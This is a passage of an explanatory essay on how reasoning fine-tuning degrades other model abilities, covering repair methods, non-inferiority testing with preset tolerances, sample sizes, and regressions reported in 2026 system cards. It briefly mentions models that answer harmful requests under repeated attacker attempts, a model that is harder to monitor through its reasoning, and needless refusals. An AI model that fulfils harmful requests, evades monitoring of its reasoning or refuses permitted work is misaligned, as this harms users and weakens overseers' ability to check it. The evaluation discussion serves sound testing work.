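The conflict with the survey is harder to explain, but a likely reason is how much training changes the model. Human-feedback training usually starts from a model that already follows instructions and often includes a KL penalty, so it may not change the model much. Averaging two similar models tends to produce a working model, but the average of two very different ones may do neither job well. Averaging with a base model as the starting checkpoint can also bring back its rambling.

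The two studies also counted losses differently. Harmon and colleagues tracked individual questions, which can reveal losses that would not show in the human-feedback study's scores.

### Repair the model afterwards

A developer who discovers the loss only after training may be able to reverse some of it with a second round of tuning. In the legal experiments by Thede and colleagues, preference tuning with DPO reversed some of the loss in several abilities. Llama recovered most of its instruction following. Its answers had covered 14.1% less of the relevant information than the starting model's, and after DPO they covered 4.8% more. Mathematics recovered partly and programming less consistently, while some of the damage to multi-turn conversation remained.

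DPO also caused some losses when applied directly to the starting models, lowering multilingual scores by about 9% and making Llama refuse 7.1% fewer unsafe requests. Part of the recovery may also have come from the new data, since 60% of the preference pairs were general.

Retraining on the model's own earlier replies repairs losses with fewer resources, though it worked better for Qwen models than for Llama 3.3 70B. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports a similar result from controlled experiments, in which a little further training on some of the pretraining data revived abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Most people who tune an open model don't have its pretraining data, so replies from the starting checkpoint are the practical substitute. A developer should collect these replies before tuning, or at least keep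 a copy of the checkpoint.

Either kind of repair can also weaken the new reasoning skill, so the developer should rerun the reasoning tests as well as the tests that showed the loss.

The last column below rates the evidence for reasoning tuning in particular, not for tuning in general.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | Evidence for reasoning tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Most abilities, especially those that need long answers | Often one to three points of gain; sometimes more passes | Moderate: repeated SFT results, some with written working, but not with very long traces |
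| TALR | Instruction following, mathematics and programming | Two to three points of gain on average | Weak: small models and one medical task |
| Fresh answers from the model itself | Most abilities tested | Computing time; no help on problems it never solves | Moderate: small models and short runs |
| Reworded solutions | The model's existing reasoning style | Rewriting and checking | Moderate for later safety training; weak for teaching reasoning |
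| On-policy distillation, including SDFT | Most abilities tested | Slower training; a capable teacher | Weak to moderate: few comparisons, mostly on other tasks |
| Replay, including RECAP | Mainly the abilities in the replayed data | Several points of gain with equal weights; little with RECAP | Weak for text models: the main test used images and short traces |
| KL penalty | Little beyond the training task | Up to four points of gain | Moderate evidence that it adds little |
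| LoRA | Most abilities, more so at low rank | Often much of the gain | Moderate for adding refusals; weak for teaching reasoning |
| Weight averaging | Most abilities, more so near the starting weights | Often much of the gain | Moderate evidence that it is unreliable |
| DPO after SFT | Instruction following and fuller answers | Possible losses in other languages and refusals | Weak: legal and medical tuning |
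| Retraining on earlier replies | Abilities the model still has but no longer uses | A short run; possibly some of the gain | Moderate for Qwen models; weak for others |

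## Deciding whether a loss is acceptable

Even with these precautions, a developer often ends up with a model that reasons better but does something else slightly worse. Whether to use it depends on how much loss its users can tolerate. The developer should set that limit for each ability before looking at any results.

### Set the tolerance first

A tolerance, which statisticians call a margin, is the largest loss the developer will accept in one ability. The developer should set it based on how people will use the model. Suppose that each day a company's help desk passes 10,000 factual questions to a model, and its staff can correct up to 200 extra mistakes. The tolerance for factual recall is then 2 percentage points (200 out of 10,000). The same company might accept a loss of 10 points in Swahili if no customer writes in it.

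Choosing the tolerance after seeing the results is risky because the choice can determine the conclusion. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, compared 15 pairs of test conditions. Only three pairs counted as equivalent with a tolerance of 5 points, but all 15 did with a tolerance of 10. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, so it treats them only as bounds on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence.

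Few researchers seem to set a tolerance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

### Test against the tolerance

Suppose the help desk's developer tests recall with 1,000 questions, and the tuned model loses 30 answers and gains 20. The net loss is 1.0 point, and the paired error formula gives a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.4. The interval includes zero, so the drop isn't statistically significant. But it also includes losses above 2 points, so the developer can't yet conclude that the loss is acceptable.

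"No significant drop" is a poor standard because the easiest way to meet it is to test the model on fewer questions. A non-inferiority test instead starts by assuming that the loss is at least as large as the tolerance, and the model passes only if the upper limit of the interval is below the tolerance. Here the upper limit is 2.4 and the tolerance is 2, so the model doesn't pass. The loss hasn't been shown to be unacceptable either, since that would require a lower limit above 2, so the developer needs to test the model on more questions.

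A loss can also be statistically significant but still acceptable. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a 70-billion-weight Llama model that kept part of its working memory in a less precise format. It lost 0.29 points over 20,282 questions, a significant drop. The upper limit of the 95% interval for the loss is about 0.6 points, so the model would easily pass with a tolerance of 2 points.

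With the same flip rates, about 1,900 questions would bring the help desk's upper limit down to 2, provided the measured loss stayed at 1.0. That is too optimistic for planning. Even if the true loss is exactly 1.0, the measured loss will come out higher about half the time, and the model will then fail. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs roughly

N = 7.85 × (F + BT) / (tolerance − expected loss)²

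where F and BT are the shares of answers lost and gained. This gives about 3,900 questions if the true loss is 1 point, and 980 if it is zero.

Singh gives similar figures for compressed models, using a 90% interval. With a tolerance of 2 points and typical flip rates, MMLU needs 2,164 questions and the science test GPQA needs 749, because fewer answers flip on GPQA. The widely used Diamond version of GPQA has only 198 questions. The required sample sizes give the one-sided test a developer needs here an 80% chance of success when the models are equally good. Singh attributes that 80% chance to a two-sided equivalence test, but the formula gives that test about a 60% chance.

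Reasoning tuning often changes more answers than compression does. In Harmon and colleagues' survey, R1-Distill-Qwen 32B went from right to wrong on 6% of questions and from wrong to right on 10%, even after correction for guessing. At that flip rate, if the true net loss were zero, a tester would need about 3,100 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is less than 2 points.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping questions whose results rarely change. When they ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness, the results never changed on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Dropping these questions works well for compression but is riskier for reasoning tuning, because a real loss would be clearest on the questions that the checkpoint always gets right.

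### Compare recipes at equal gain

A tuning recipe that teaches a model little usually does little damage. Suppose two teams each offer the help desk a tuned checkpoint. Checkpoint A gained 14 points in mathematics and lost 2.5 in factual recall, while B gained 6 and lost 1.2. With 4,000 recall questions and a margin of error of about 0.7 points, the upper limit on B's loss is 1.9 points, so B passes and A fails.

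That comparison makes recipe B look gentler. To check, the developer trains with each recipe at four learning rates:

| Learning rate | A: gain | A: loss | B: gain | B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Low | 9 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Medium (the two checkpoints) | 14 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| High | 18 | 6.0 | 8 | 2.6 |

Recipe A loses less than recipe B at every gain both can reach. For a gain of 6 points, A would lose about 0.7 points and B loses 1.2. Checkpoint A failed because its team trained it too hard. The developer should choose recipe A at the low learning rate, which gains more and loses less than checkpoint B. It gains 9 points and loses 1.0, with an upper limit of 1.7 on the loss.

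Shenfeld and colleagues used this kind of comparison for RL and SFT. It is fair only if both recipes get about the same number of attempts, since more attempts are likely to produce a better result. The lowest of several measured losses is also partly due to luck, so the developer should retest the chosen checkpoint on fresh questions. If the curves cross, the better recipe depends on how much gain the developer needs. Each ability needs its own curve, because a recipe that preserves recall may still damage instruction following.

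### Severity labels are conventions

Published labels such as "moderate" can't replace a tolerance. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting moderate when it affects 15% of questions, plus or minus 5, after correction for guessing. Thede and colleagues apply their labels to relative changes on CapTrack, calling a fall of 1 to 5% minor, 5 to 10% moderate, 10 to 20% major and anything larger catastrophic.

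The two scales measure different things and can easily disagree. Here are two invented results on 1,000 open-answer questions, where lucky guesses are negligible:

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Score | Forgetting scale | CapTrack scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 80% → 71% | 9%, low | −11%, major |
| 150 | 150 | 80% → 80% | 15%, moderate | 0%, none |

On CapTrack's scale, a one-point fall is also minor if the score started at 80% but major if it started at 8%. Neither scale reflects what people use the ability for.

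### Several abilities at once

Each extra test for damage adds a chance of a false alarm. Requiring a model to pass a non-inferiority test for every ability instead makes a good model more likely to fail at least one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has a 26% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80% would take about 1.8 times as many questions in each test.

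Because a model must pass all six tests, the individual tests don't need stricter thresholds. With 95% intervals, a model whose loss in one ability is above the tolerance has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing all six is no higher. A correction for multiple tests is needed when each pass leads to its own decision. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed programming models of several sizes with a tolerance of 3 points. After this correction, the 3-billion-weight model passed clearly, but two others just missed the 5% threshold, with p-values of 0.051.

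Averaging the abilities would need fewer questions, but it can hide a loss in one of them. Kübler and colleagues found an overall drop of only 0.11 points in a Llama model whose weights were stored in 8 bits. The drop was not significant in a test on the pooled questions (p = 0.21), but a test based on the largest drop on any one benchmark was significant (p = 0.014). They recommend flagging a loss if either of these tests, or a third that combines the separate p-values, is significant. In theory this could triple the rate of false alarms, though the increase was usually smaller in their simulations.

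I think most developers should require a pass only for the few abilities their users depend on, and use alarms for the rest. The help desk might require passes for recall, instruction following and refusals, and investigate other losses only when an alarm goes off.

### Abilities where any loss matters

Measuring a loss as a percentage of the original score is especially misleading for refusals of dangerous requests. If a model's refusal rate falls from 99.6% to 98.8%, CapTrack's scale counts this as no forgetting, even though the share of dangerous requests the model fulfils has tripled from 0.4% to 1.2%.

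No test can show that a model meets a tolerance of zero failures. If a model refuses all N requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N (at 95% confidence), or 1% after 300 requests. A developer can instead set a maximum failure rate above zero. To show that its rate is below 0.1%, the model would have to refuse about 3,000 requests in a row.

Gains in refusing dangerous requests shouldn't offset losses, because refusing one more request doesn't undo the harm of fulfilling another. The tester should count the lost refusals separately and have someone read each one.

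A small drop in a model's refusal rate also matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. In some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model succeeds only if it resists every attempt. A model that refuses 99.9% of independent attempts has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, and one that refuses 99% has about a 63% chance. Evaluators also need a separate limit on needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would pass all of these tests.

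### What laboratories report

Laboratories publish system cards or model cards with new models, and the 2026 cards report some regressions. The cards mostly compare a new model with the laboratory's earlier models rather than with its own starting checkpoint, so the losses could come from any stage of training.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that safety violations across several languages rose by 5.4 percentage points from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which the company calls a slight regression, and that needless refusals rose by 1.1 points. Staff reviewed the losses and found them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or not egregious. The card doesn't give the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell whether violations rose from 1% to 6.4% or from 40% to 45.4%. The company also reports that the model met required launch thresholds for child safety. This is close to setting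 a tolerance in advance, but the card doesn't give the thresholds.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 also declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, "within error bars", but a loss within them may still be larger than a user can accept.

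OpenAI similarly says a regression on hateful image requests was not statistically significant. It gives more prominence to another loss, that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor.

Small losses can also build up over several versions. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass with a tolerance of 2, but together they would lose 7.5. Readers can't always add up the changes from successive cards because scores in earlier cards may not be comparable, as both OpenAI and Google DeepMind warn. A developer can measure the total loss by also testing each new version against one fixed older model.

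A laboratory's choice of headline scores can also hide losses. Fortune (2026) reported that the scores OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra were the highest it reached at any effort setting. A model could improve on that measure and still get worse at the setting most people use.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can compare published scores, but a single pair of scores may mislead. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's scores on one test fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. The apparently large increase in failures may reflect an unusually high result for GPT-5.4, since the older GPT-5.2 had scored 97.1%.

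A better check is to run both versions on the same questions while both are still available, and to save every answer. This tests the whole product, which may include more than the model. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Mercor, another evaluator, found that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on a software test after its re-release, and attributed the drop to a new safety classifier. The drop affected users, but it doesn't show that the model's weights lost any ability.

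Users who depend on particular answers should keep their own list of questions and retest the model on them after every update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that predicts in all cases which questions a model will stop answering correctly after an update.

If no earlier version is available, an outsider can't measure the loss but can still set a minimum score. A help desk that needs 90% accuracy can require the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy to be above 90%, whatever the model scored before tuning.
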